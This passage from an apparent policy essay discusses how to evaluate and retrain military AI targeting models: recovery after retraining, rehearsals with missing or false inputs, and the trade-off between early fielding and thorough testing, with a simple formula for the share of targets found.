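An evaluator can also measure how quickly a model recovers. After the held-out test, developers receive labelled images from the missing campaign in batches, perhaps 100, then 500, then 2,000. The evaluator records the model's score and the days elapsed after each batch. Commanders can then use the result, for example that the model took nine days and 2,000 images to get from 30 percent to 60.

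Testers should time the whole process, from collecting the images to delivering the new model to its users. Training may take only a night. If each image takes two minutes to label, 10,000 images take about 333 hours, or just over two eight-hour days for 20 people. Collecting the images could take far longer if clouds cover the area or the enemy shoots down the drones.

Such a test is likely to overstate how well the model will perform in a new war, because the images already exist and people have had years to work out what they show. In a new war, an analyst may not know whether a shape under a net is a launcher or a dummy. The enemy may also change its camouflage while the developers are still training the model on last week's images.

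#### Taking inputs away

The last check is a rehearsal in which some inputs are late, damaged, missing or false. The evaluator runs one scenario with everything working, then repeats it without satellite images or with jammed video, and compares the results. According to the manual, testers should use simulation to explore how a system performs in degraded states, and should also test how it withstands deliberate attacks, such as corruption of a model's data.

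CENTCOM's platform had 179 data sources in 2024, which gives 15,931 possible pairs of failures, too many for testers to try. Testers would do better to group the sources by what they depend on and remove one whole group at a time, because losing a single satellite link or data centre might cut off 30 sources at once.

The test should cover the staff as well as the software. One question in the manual is whether users can recognise when a system is outside the conditions in which it performs as expected. Rehearsing with false data is harder and more important than rehearsing with missing data, because a missing feed leaves a gap on the screen while a false one can look normal. Testers can invent plausible jamming and fake signals, but a peer enemy will presumably keep its best methods secret until it needs them.

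### Fielding early and retraining fast

There is a serious case for spending less time on testing. If every test uses a substitute for the real war, months of further testing may add little, whereas a week of real use shows which failures matter. Drew Cukor built Project Maven on that view. The January 2026 strategy, as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, also holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains of slow procurement and of the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" to training and doctrine, although it does not blame testing.

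Whether retraining can make up for a bad start depends on how much of the war is over by the time it works. Suppose a model finds 30 percent of targets before retraining and 70 percent afterwards, and let f be the share of all the war's targets that appear before the new version arrives. Then

share of targets found = 30f + 70(1 − f) = 70 − 40f percent

In a counterinsurgency campaign that lasts ten years at a steady pace, 90 days of retraining is about 2.5 percent of the war, and the model finds 69 percent of the targets overall. In a short war where 95 percent of the targets appear in the first 90 days, it finds 32 percent. If retraining takes only ten days in the short war, and perhaps 40 percent of the targets have appeared by then, the model finds 54 percent.

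The main reply to the case for early fielding is that there may not be time to retrain a model once a war starts. Retraining worked for Maven in Ukraine, but it took about three months, and the United States was not under attack. An invasion of Taiwan might succeed or fail in the first few weeks, while US forces were losing some of the satellites and data links that retraining needs. The most important targets might also appear first. A model would need to recognise landing ships, for example, before the troops were ashore.

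The reply is strongest against fielding a model that has not been tested in the conditions of the new war. It is weaker against fielding models quickly, because testers can do much of the work for a good test before the model exists. Once they have an independent set of images sorted by condition, running a new model on it may take only hours, which would fit within the 30 days that the Pentagon allows for new commercial models. The letter from the Office of Senator Warren cites an earlier GAO finding that the Pentagon's policies for most of its weapons spending largely omit involving testers early. Involving them early could save time and improve the tests. But testers would have to keep adding new images, because developers who see a score every month will gradually adjust their models to the test.

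The Pentagon could also field a model early for some tasks and not others. A detector that helps analysts search old video can be useful while it is still unreliable, if the analysts know how often it is wrong. A model that ranks targets for a strike needs to be more reliable. In both cases, early use improves the model only if somebody records its mistakes.

An army that plans to retrain a model in the first week of a war must have labellers, spare data links and a way to approve the new version in place before the fighting starts. Exercises can measure how long labelling, data transfer and approval take, but the images will still show an enemy that the organisers invented.
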